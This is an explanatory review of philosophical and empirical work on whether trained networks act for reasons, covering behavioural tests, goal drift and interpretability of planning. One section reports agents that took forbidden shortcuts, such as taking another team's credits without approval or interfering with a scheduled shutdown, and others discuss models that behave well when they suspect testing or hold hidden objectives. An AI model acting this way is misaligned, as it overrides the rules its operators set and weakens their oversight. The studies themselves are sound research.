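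Keshet also says that statistical correlations govern the output, and that training never uses text the model has sampled itself. The second claim is true of base-model training, but reward training scores the model's own samples. Neither training objective determines what the network computes. Keshet claims that these systems fail even Fischer and Ravizza's condition of responsiveness to reasons. That condition concerns what a mechanism would do if the reasons changed, so a description of the architecture cannot show that a network fails it.

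His argument about intentionality is harder to answer. He draws on John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols that refer only to other symbols could have meaning of their own. One reply uses Dretske's account, in which the bird's internal state represents pellets because of its role in the bird's learning, whether or not anyone interprets it. A network's states might acquire content in the same way.

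Keshet could answer that the state still means nothing to the network. If he means that the network has no experiences, his premise is about consciousness, and there is no agreed way to test a network for that. If he means something else, he needs to say what meaning requires beyond a history of learning. He replies to functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not make a system's states meaningful to it. This reply does not help him, because functionalists also care about the roles that states play inside the system.

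The argument from symbols applies most directly to networks trained on text alone. Keshet extends it to models that process images or sound, citing evidence that text dominates what they produce. This evidence suggests that such models make poor use of their other inputs, but that is a matter of degree. It also has little bearing on a robot whose movements change what it senses.

### Taking a consideration to favour an action

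In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) asks whether robots have motivating reasons as well as explanatory ones. For him, the question is whether they ever act in light of considerations they take to favour what they do.

A robot's programming and surroundings together explain its behaviour. Sandis calls the programming a structuring cause and the surroundings a triggering cause. Dretske used the same terms, and held that meaning helps explain a learned action through its structuring cause. For example, a bird's visual state triggers pecking because learning connected the two, and learning connected them because the state indicated pellets. A complete causal explanation of a robot's behaviour therefore does not rule out that it acts for reasons, just as explaining a person's actions by their upbringing and circumstances does not rule out that they do.

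Whether a trained network can act for reasons depends on what "take to favour" means. If it means judging that something is a reason, many young children don't act for reasons, and the regress threatened by Boghossian's condition comes back. Schlosser's weaker conditions include being aware of being moved by the consideration and being ready to offer it as a justification. Language models readily offer considerations, but it remains an open question whether they have the required awareness and whether the considerations they offer are connected in the right way with what they do.

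Graff (2026), in *Decision-makers without Reasons*, argues that neither of the main accounts of motivating reasons allows us to attribute such reasons to AI systems, so it is misleading to explain their outputs by "their reasons". Graff also offers an account of moral reasons, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's work, on which present and foreseeable AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share our "form of life", roughly the common activities and responses that give our moral language its point. But a form of life can be shared to different degrees. Dogs take part in some human activities, and so do machines that work alongside people, so the argument needs a principled account of how much sharing is enough.

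### Being held to what one says

The philosopher Robert Brandom compares making an assertion to making a move in a game in which others keep score. The speaker takes on a commitment that others can hold her to. She can lose her entitlement to it if it conflicts with something else she accepts, and must then withdraw or repair what she said. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses this standard to ask whether a language model gives reasons or only text that resembles them.

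In November 2025, Muhammad asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model recommended regulation instead of a ban, partly because such companions can provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad asked it to reconsider the question in terms such as "manipulative targeting", and it adopted the terms but kept its conclusion. Muhammad then told it to suppose long-term studies had shown that AI companions worsen mental health. The model acknowledged the conflict and said a ban would become more defensible, but it did not say outright that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described a revision without fully making one.

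A single short conversation is weak evidence, and a careful person might also have answered "if the data showed this", since the studies were hypothetical. Muhammad accepts that people hedge in the same way, but argues that others can later remind a person of what she said, and she can treat a correction as binding from then on, whereas the reader supplies most of the continuity in Claude's case.

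The commitment argument concerns memory and social standing. A chatbot that keeps nothing from a conversation cannot be bound by it, but developers can give a model a record of its past statements that its later answers can depend on. It is less clear what it would mean to hold a model accountable if nothing is at stake for it. The argument also concerns giving reasons, which is different from acting on them. Someone who never tells anyone why she moved house still moved for a reason. The argument therefore gives good grounds for not accepting a model's explanation in place of an accountable person's justification, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model does not act for reasons.

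### Who else would fail

The proposed requirements concern quite different things, and several would exclude more than machines.

| Requirement | What it concerns | Who or what else would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actions learned for their later effects (Butlin) | Training | Hearts, thermostats and image classifiers |
| Belief about what the action will bring about (Ashton and Franklin, following Duff) | The information that guides the action | Habits in the psychologist's sense |
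| States with meaning for the system itself (Keshet) | Consciousness, on one reading | Any animals that have no experiences |
| Recognition of reasons as reasons (Keshet) | Self-understanding | Animals, young children and many practised adult actions |
| Commitments that others can hold one to (Muhammad) | Memory and social standing | Animals and infants |
| A shared form of life (Graff) | Social practice | Some animals, and perhaps intelligent aliens |

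Butlin could be right that forward search is enough for a modest form of acting for reasons, even if Keshet is right that nobody should blame a chatbot. A critic can consistently say that animals don't act for reasons either, but then the objection is no longer specific to machines. It would be inconsistent to say that a cat acts for reasons because of how it stalks a bird, but deny that a network does because it cannot reflect on its reasons. Consciousness might be a relevant difference, but the critic would have to explain why a reason can guide an action only if the action involves experience.

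In *Reasons for Non-Agents*, Watkins (2025) rejects the usual assumption that normative reasons exist only for agents. Watkins argues that there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound when exposed to smoke, and for a Venus flytrap to close around its prey. This would be a problem for theories that define normative reasons by the standards of good practical reasoning, because neither the detector nor the flytrap reasons. A defender could reply that the smoke gives the residents a reason to want the alarm to sound, but gives the detector none.

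If Watkins is right, something may count in favour of what a trained network does even if the network is not an agent. But it does not follow that the network acts for reasons. A smoke detector has no motivating reason for sounding its alarm, even when there is reason for it to do so.

### Building reasons into an agent

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose adding explicit reasons to a reinforcement learner. In their example, an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge as fast as it can. It may push off anyone standing in its way, and people who fall into the water drown unless it helps them. A separate module contains two rules, in a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty:

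δ₁: a person is on the bridge → wait

δ₂: a person is drowning → rescue them

δ₁ < δ₂

The last line gives the rescue rule priority. A fact triggers a rule, and the rule then binds the agent unless it conflicts with a triggered rule of higher priority. If someone is on the bridge and nobody is drowning, the agent must wait. If someone is also drowning and the agent can both wait and rescue them, both rules bind it. If the person on the bridge blocks the way to the one in the water, the agent cannot do both, and only the rescue rule binds it. The module removes every action that breaks a binding rule, and the agent chooses among the rest. If the priorities leave a conflict unresolved, it picks one consistent set of duties at random.

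The agent learns its rules from a "moral judge", a person or program that tells it what it should have done and why. For example, an agent that ignored a drowning person would add the rescue rule after being corrected. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first prototype with a program as the judge. In initial tests, the agent learned to derive duties from reasons and acted in line with them, but the tests also revealed limitations in the design.

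This design lets an observer see which fact led to the rescue, and check by deleting the rule. But the module starts from labels such as "a person is drowning". Baum and colleagues assume that the agent already has these labels and knows which moves would begin a rescue. If a robot applied the drowning label to everyone in the water, even people swimming for pleasure, the explicit moral rule would be triggered by the cue of someone being in the water, whether or not they were drowning.

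Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it, and externally justified if the reasons there actually are favour it. Following the rules guarantees only internal justification, so external justification depends heavily on what the judge teaches the agent. Dargasz suggests that an agent that pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning is arguably reasoning soundly, but many people would say its judge had taught it the wrong priority.

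Graff extends Horty's logic by giving the rules numerical weights, so that several weak reasons can add up, and sketches how a system could learn the weights with the method used to train neural networks. Graff aims for a system that responds to morally relevant features in a limited domain, but does not think this would give a machine moral reasons. Graff doubts that AI systems could respond to such features reliably across a wide range of situations, because they lack the skill of seeing which features matter, and nobody has been able to write that skill down as rules.

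## Behavioural tests that separate reasons from cues

An agent that acts for a reason should act differently when the reason goes away, whereas an agent that follows a cue should carry on as long as the cue is there. Reason and cue usually occur together in training, so an experimenter has to separate them, and the basic design for doing this has four conditions.

| | Reason present | Reason absent |
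|---|---|---|
| **Cue present** | Both agents act | The reason-responsive agent stops, but the cue-driven agent still acts |
| **Cue absent** | The reason-responsive agent acts, but the cue-driven agent does not | Neither agent acts |

An agent that acts on reasons and one that acts on cues behave differently only when the reason is present without the cue, or the cue without the reason. These conditions often never came up in training. An experimenter needs to test both, because an agent that freezes in any unfamiliar situation looks reason-responsive when only the cue is present, and an agent that acts indiscriminately looks reason-responsive when only the reason is present.

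Many agents respond partly to each. If p₁₀ is how often an agent acts when the cue is present and the reason absent, and the other three conditions follow the same pattern, then

effect of the reason = ½ [(p₁₁ − p₁₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀)]

effect of the cue = ½ [(p₁₁ − p₀₁) + (p₁₀ − p₀₀)]

Suppose an agent acts 95% of the time when a reason and a cue are both present, 60% with the cue alone, 50% with the reason alone and 5% with neither. The reason then adds 40 percentage points on average and the cue adds 50. Calling this agent either reason-responsive or cue-driven would leave out about half of what controls its behaviour.

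### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which the player has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In the standard version, the player starts at the left end of every level and the coin is at the right end. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. Their reinforcement-learning agent could still get past the obstacles, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

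Moving the coin creates both mixed conditions in one level: an end without a coin, and a coin away from the end. The agent failed in both. Agents trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was. That rules out the end of the level as their cue, but they might still have followed anything that looked like a coin. An experimenter would have to add lookalikes that earn no reward to test this. Each contrast tests one reason against one cue, so the experimenter has to guess the cue in advance.

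### Making the outcome certain

Devaluation removes the reason for an action by making its outcome worthless. Guaranteeing the outcome whatever the agent does also removes the reason. Ward and colleagues base their definition of intention on this idea. Roughly, an agent that takes action *a* intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were also sure to lead to that outcome.

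The exact definition uses a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram of the agent's decision, the chance events around it and the agent's utility, with arrows for causal influence. Each variable except the decision has a function that determines its value from the variables that point to it. A setting is a full specification of the background conditions, and the model assigns each setting a probability. In this definition, the diagram represents the world as the agent believes it to be.

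Suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed any policy in a reference set. It intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables *O* in setting *e* if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, and for each variable in *Y* there is a set of settings in which to hold it fixed. For every variable in *O*, that set includes *e*.
2. Some alternative policy π′ in the reference set satisfies E[ΣU | π] ≤ E[ΣU | π′, *Y* fixed]. ΣU is the agent's total utility, and "*Y* fixed" means that in the chosen settings each variable in *Y* takes the value it would have had under π.
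3. No smaller set of variables, and no smaller set of settings for any of them, satisfies the inequality.

In the earlier lever example, pressing yields 4 and not pressing yields 0. If the food, worth 5, comes anyway, not pressing yields 5. Since 4 ≤ 5, the second condition holds, and an agent that was pressing for the food stops. If the food isn't guaranteed, the inequality becomes 4 ≤ 0, which is false, so the food is needed and the third condition also holds. The agent therefore intends to get the food. Psychologists use a similar test called contingency degradation, in which the food need not be certain to come without pressing.

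The third condition excludes side effects. Suppose the lever also clicks when pressed. Making only the click certain would leave the value of not pressing at 0, so the click is not the agent's reason for pressing. Making both the food and the click certain satisfies the inequality, but making the food certain is enough, so the third condition excludes the click.

The definition refers to sets of variables because one reason may not be enough to explain an action. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would not give for only one of these benefits. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 5, so giving yields 7. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she gave, keeping the money would yield 4, so she would still give. If she were guaranteed two, keeping the money would yield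 8, so she would keep it. She intends all three benefits because each belongs to a pair that is just large enough to change her decision. Giving also puts her on a mailing list for a newsletter, but she does not intend to receive it because it belongs to no such pair.

The settings matter because an agent can intend an outcome in some of them and only benefit from it in others. A system that recommends addictive videos intends its users to watch them, because if they were going to watch anyway, any other recommendation would work as well. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the system earns the same reward but does not intend the viewing, since it would have happened whatever the system showed.

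### From beliefs to observable behaviour

Researchers usually can't inspect what a trained network believes about causes and effects, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition, in which the causal diagram represents the actual environment. The experimenter fixes the outcome and observes whether the agent's policy changes. If it does, and no smaller intervention would have changed it, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome. The two definitions agree if the agent would choose the best policy after any change to its environment and would switch policies only to gain utility.

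The first CoinRun agent failed this test. When the experimenters put the coin right in front of it, so that it was almost certain to get the coin, it still ran to the end of the level. The agent trained with coins in varied places passed because it no longer ran to the end. A complete test would also have to fix the coin together with every other outcome, in case the coin was one of several joint reasons. Ward and colleagues admit this is infeasible, and claim only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent.

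They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised him to chew an aspirin. By the behavioural definition, the model had intended him to seek help.

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read mechanically, this result implies that the model had intended to teach him, which is hard to accept. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence both established that the user knew how to make C-4 and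 introduced a word that could act as a cue for refusal. A control message that named the explosive without claiming to know how to make it would have separated the two effects.

The behavioural definition also applies very widely, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. A thermostat would satisfy it, because it stops heating when something else has warmed the room. Davidson's unnerved climber might too. If someone else had already taken the other man's weight, nothing would have unnerved him and his grip would have held. His behaviour depends on the outcome, but he did not let go in order to bring it about. The theorem does not cover him, because trembling is not the best response to every situation, but an experimenter who saw only these two cases would not know that.

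### Inability and indifference

An agent that does not act on a reason may be indifferent to it, but it may also be unable to recognise it or do anything about it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations by comparing what an agent achieves with what its abilities would allow. They define goal-directedness as

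GD = (E[R | π] − E[R | π₀]) / (max E[R | π*c*] − E[R | π₀])

R is the agent's total reward, π is its policy, and π₀ acts at random. The maximum is over all policies π*c* with the agent's level of relevant ability. A score of 1 means the agent uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is equally likely to be any height from 5 to 10 centimetres. The model can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is noisy. Two blocks picked at random make a 15-centimetre tower on average. Suppose one model measures well enough to reach 17 centimetres but reaches only 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. Another measures so badly that it could reach only 16, and it does. Its score is 1, although its towers are shorter.

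Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's ability by asking it only to work out the height of a single block, then simulating the towers it would have built with errors of that size. In spring 2025 they ran this height task and three harder building tasks on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most models did not use their abilities fully, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and then built an inferior pair of towers without measuring again.

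Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, but even the encouraged model fell well short of what it could do. These models are now old, but the comparison works for any model. It assumes that a model shows its full ability on a short task given on its own, and it covers only the goal in the prompt. A developer may also have trained the model to finish quickly or write briefly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing a competing goal.

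Full use of ability does not prove that an agent acts on reasons, because a routine of measuring every block five times could score just as well. Everitt and colleagues recognise a similar problem with using the number of measurements a model takes before it gives an estimate as another measure of persistence. A high number may reflect deliberate care, or the model may be stuck repeating the same output, as language models sometimes are.

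### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* accounts for ability in its grid-world experiments by changing irrelevant features while keeping the difficulty constant. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B, sees the whole grid as text and moves one square at a time towards a goal. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities. They ran the agent ten times on each grid and stopped each run after 1.5 times the number of moves in the shortest route.

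The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It was perfect on open grids but fell to 66.6% in the densest mazes. If the researchers had compared only an easy familiar grid with a hard unfamiliar one, they could have mistaken this loss of ability for reliance on a cue.

The researchers reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes affects the length of the shortest route. The agent's performance did not change significantly on any measure. An agent that had learned to head for the lower right corner, for example, would have done worse on at least some of these grids. This is good evidence that the agent was not relying on simple cues of position, but the test did not cover other kinds of cue.

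In one test, the researchers added a key to the grid. In the first version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent needed the key to open it. The agent collected the key and reached the goal in every run. In the second version, the researchers removed the door but left the key, so the cue was present but the reason to collect it was absent. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

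The fall from 100% to 17% suggests that the agent mostly collected the key because it needed it. The remaining 17% suggests that the key itself also attracted the agent, though less strongly. The 75% figure is less striking than it sounds, because 97.2% of moves were optimal and a random wrong move would sometimes head for the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not always override that association.

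A third version had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% in a matching grid without one. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to the distraction, but they ran only 100 pairs, and chance alone could easily produce a four-point gap. The preference for the route with the key is better supported. But it need not be a failure to respond to reasons, because the routes were equally good and the agent had to take one. The second version is a clearer test, since a detour for the key there adds moves and gains nothing.

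### When a forbidden shortcut becomes useful

Grid worlds give an agent few reasons to act, and none of them conflict. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents office-like computer tasks in which a shortcut would help but the rules usually forbade it. In one task, a team's cloud services were about to slow down because its budget had run short. The agent could follow the official process of reducing usage and requesting an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included overriding maintenance controls and interfering with a scheduled shutdown.

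Each of the seven tasks had eight versions, which differed in features such as how useful the shortcut was. Ten models attempted every version of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the files and accounts to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the results don't depend on what the model wrote about its motives. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Seven of the eight versions, with 210 runs each, provide the most direct evidence about the agents' reasons.

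| Rule on the shortcut | Stated stakes | Official route | Shortcut useful? | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Medium | Open | Yes | 1.9% |
| Vague | Medium | Open | Yes | 6.7% |
| Forbidden | Critical | Open | Yes | 1.9% |
| Forbidden | Critical and existential | Open | Yes | 1.4% |
| Permitted | Medium | Open | Yes | 8.1% |
| Permitted | Medium | Open | No | 0.5% |
| Forbidden | Medium | Blocked | Yes | 17.6% |

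Blocking the official route made the forbidden shortcut the only way to finish and raised its use by 15.7 points. Telling the agents that success was critical did not change how often they used it. The official route was still open in the high-stakes versions, so higher stakes gave the agents more reason to finish the task but no more reason to break a rule to do it. An agent that responds to reasons and an agent that ignores the stakes would both have behaved this way. Combining critical stakes with a blocked route would have distinguished the two, but no version did this.

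The cleanest comparison is between the two versions that permitted the shortcut, because they differed only in whether it was useful. The rate of taking the shortcut fell from 8.1% to 0.5% when it no longer helped. As with the key without a door, the agents still had the opportunity but no reason to take it. They almost never did, so availability alone was not enough to trigger the shortcut.

Most of the effect came from a few models and tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for two-thirds of the cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 reduced usage and then transferred the missing 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Each response makes sense under some ranking of the reasons, so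 the models may differ in how much weight they give a rule.

The weight agents give a rule depends partly on how prominent the rule is. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18. The reminder gave no new reason, since the rule had been in force all along. It may have drawn the model's attention to a neglected reason or acted as a cue for caution. Reminding the agent equally firmly of a rule unrelated to the shortcut could help distinguish these explanations.

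### Goals that drift

An agent can start a task for a good reason and continue after that reason no longer applies. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. An agent may keep searching for information after it has found what it needs, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. A checking agent may keep rejecting answers that are already good enough.

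Much of the experimental work uses a simulated investment fund from Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. The instructions give a language model one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The two goals call for different stocks, so its trades show which one it is following. News stories and emails then pressure it to pursue the other goal without telling it to switch.

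A model that responds to such pressure may be acting on a reason rather than lapsing into habit. For example, an email about polluted groundwater gives a real reason not to maximise profits, and a model that sells the polluting stocks may be responding to that reason. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that developers train models to have. Drift under pressure is therefore better evidence of disobedience than of cue-following.

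In a further experiment that isolates a cue better, Arike and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies and actions with strings of nonsense, then let it continue. Earlier nonsense gives a model no reason to produce more, but the more of it there was, the further the models strayed from their goal. Filling the same space with a single repeated token usually had a much smaller effect, so text length alone did not explain the result. The researchers conclude that models tend to match the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

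Newer models withstand direct pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the fund with models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that do not) / total budget

A fund with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The newer models' drift stayed at or near zero over 30 steps of pressure.

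Menon and colleagues then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model that had already drifted. The instructions still named the original goal, but the record contained 30 steps of trades that went against it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. The influence of an inherited record varies a good deal with the task, since all but one of the newer models recovered from one in an emergency-room simulation where they had to put patients in order.

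The inherited record might be a cue, but it might also be evidence about the current policy. An employee who takes over a fund and sees a long run of green investments could reasonably wonder whether the policy had changed. Menon and colleagues partly guarded against this by making the instructions more explicit. GPT-5 mini did not fully return to the goal under a vaguer prompt but did under the clearer one, which suggests that some apparent drift is a reasonable response to ambiguity.

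A goal-reversal experiment makes that reading less plausible. Each model worked for 15 steps to maximise profits. The experimenters then rewrote its original instructions to demand low emissions but left its record of trades in place, which removed the stated reason for seeking profits while preserving the pattern of seeking them. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned at length before acting. The difference between the two versions of Claude somewhat resembles the difference between people who must respond at once and people who have time to prepare, but Menon and colleagues did not establish what the extra reasoning changed.

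### The limits of behavioural evidence

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the conversation so far and prints the next line. Within that length, it could pass any conversational test that an intelligent person could pass. Block argued that the machine would still have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself.

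The same argument applies to reasons. A large enough table could list the right action for every combination of cue and reason. Its output would change whenever the reasons changed, so it would pass every test of this kind without weighing any reasons.

A common objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, whose argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, but it does matter for trained networks. No network could store Block's table, so one that handles a very wide range of new situations must use a more compact method. That method could still be a large collection of cues, and on a narrow test a network may well have memorised the answers.

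Many policies fit any finite set of test results. Suppose a situation has ten features, each present or absent, and an agent either acts or does not. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. After an experimenter has tested 1,000 of them, the agent's behaviour in the other 24 is unknown, and 2²⁴ policies, or nearly 17 million, fit the results. Most of these policies are bizarre, and training is more likely to produce some than others, so the results still count as evidence. But the number of tests matters less than their variety. Suppose a reason-responsive agent would pass each new contrast with probability 0.95 and a cue-driven agent with probability 0.5. Ten independent passes then favour the first by 1.9¹⁰, or about 600 to 1. But an agent following a cue that agreed with the reason in all ten contrasts would pass them just as easily.

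The agent may also respond to the test itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* raises the possibility that a system with other goals behaves well because doing so serves them, as Kant's shopkeeper deals honestly when a customer might complain. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs that a model suspected it was being tested and found 11 clear cases in 1,680. The low count is reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. If a model with other goals recognised every test and behaved well each time, behavioural tests could not reveal those goals, and researchers would have to examine what the network computes.

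## Planning and heuristics inside trained networks

Researchers have to examine how a network arrives at its output to tell whether it works out its choices or resembles Block's conversation machine.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training might produce such a system, which they call a mesa-optimiser, and its objective might differ from the reward used to train it.

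In the second picture, training produces a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of responses that each suit a certain kind of situation. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, is a subtler version. A shard is a piece of computation that past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active in situations like the ones that produced those rewards. The theory holds that networks can plan, but that several context-dependent shards direct the planning rather than one fixed objective.

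| What an interpreter examines | If training produced an optimiser | If training produced a bag of heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| What the activations represent | Actions not yet taken and where they lead | Features of the present situation |
| How information flows | From later steps back to the present choice | From present features straight to the output |
| Alternatives | Several candidates, with some way to compare them | Many small influences that add up |
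| Which components matter | Much the same ones in every situation | Different ones in different situations |

A fork in chess, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, illustrates the difference. A network might favour the fork because its internal state represents the capture that will follow, or because forks have a recognisable shape on the board and usually turn out well. It might also do both, looking ahead only in certain kinds of position.

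### Arithmetic by overlapping rules

Early evidence that language models use heuristics came from arithmetic. In the 2024 paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several open models answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They used activation patching to find the parts of each model that affected the answer, then picked out the most influential neurons. They measured how strongly each neuron responded to many pairs of numbers and grouped neurons that behaved similarly. Some responded when one of the numbers, or the result, fell within a certain range, and others responded to a particular remainder or pattern of digits.

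None of these neurons has to do the subtraction. If one boosts answers between 150 and 180 and another boosts answers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get both boosts, and other neurons can narrow the choice further. To test this explanation, Nikankin and colleagues disabled the neurons whose patterns fitted a given problem. This reduced the model's accuracy much more than disabling the same number of other neurons, which is causal evidence for the explanation.

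Later work found more order among the heuristics. In the 2025 paper *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that models of similar size represent numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, a full turn plus 144, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. Circles with other numbers of positions give other remainders.

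This is a general method, and a neuron that responds to one remainder could be part of it. A correct description of single neurons can therefore miss the algorithm they carry out together. Researchers at Anthropic found something in between in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model estimates the size of a sum along one path and computes its last digit along another, but when asked how it adds, it describes the schoolbook method. None of this is planning, because a sum involves no later action to prepare for.

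### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess engines normally look ahead by running a search program alongside a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network from the engine Leela Chess Zero without the search program. The network picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers and still plays far better than most amateurs. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can intervene on one square at a time.

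In one of the chess puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, then what it has computed about h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece has moved there yet.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that ruined the winning move, then patched activations from the altered board into the network's run on the original board, one square and layer at a time. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives it. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from this square, the first move's landing square and the altered square, patching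 even the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also traced how the information travels. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions, which in this network are squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

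Other heads follow the legal moves of a particular piece. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could work out what the rook would attack from its new square. Jenner and colleagues tested this on puzzles with longer solutions by stopping the matching heads from carrying information out of that square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

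A probe could read the third move's landing square from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The probe result is correlational, but the patching and the cuts show that the information affects the choice of move.

Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a much weaker network failed, and where the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. This was usually because one player sacrificed a piece. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining 17%. The study therefore shows that a network can learn to look ahead, but not how often Leela does so in ordinary play. It also follows only one line of moves and does not test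 whether the network compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined whether Leela considers alternative lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves a probability of about a half each. Patching the square where the third move of one line would land often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, as one would expect if it weighs the later consequences of both. But the puzzles were an even narrower selection, and the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single good line.

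Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probes' accuracy on the seventh was low. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head in the twelfth layer mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had moved first, particularly if checkmate followed. A different head mattered more in longer puzzles without checkmate. In three-move puzzles where every move went to a different square, no single head mattered much.

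This specialisation fits heuristics better than it fits a single all-purpose search. But the same head handled similar patterns at different depths, which suggests something more general than memorised positions. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't establish whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. Even when the network has found a solution, it may play a different move, because later layers sometimes override the solution.

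### A plan stored square by square

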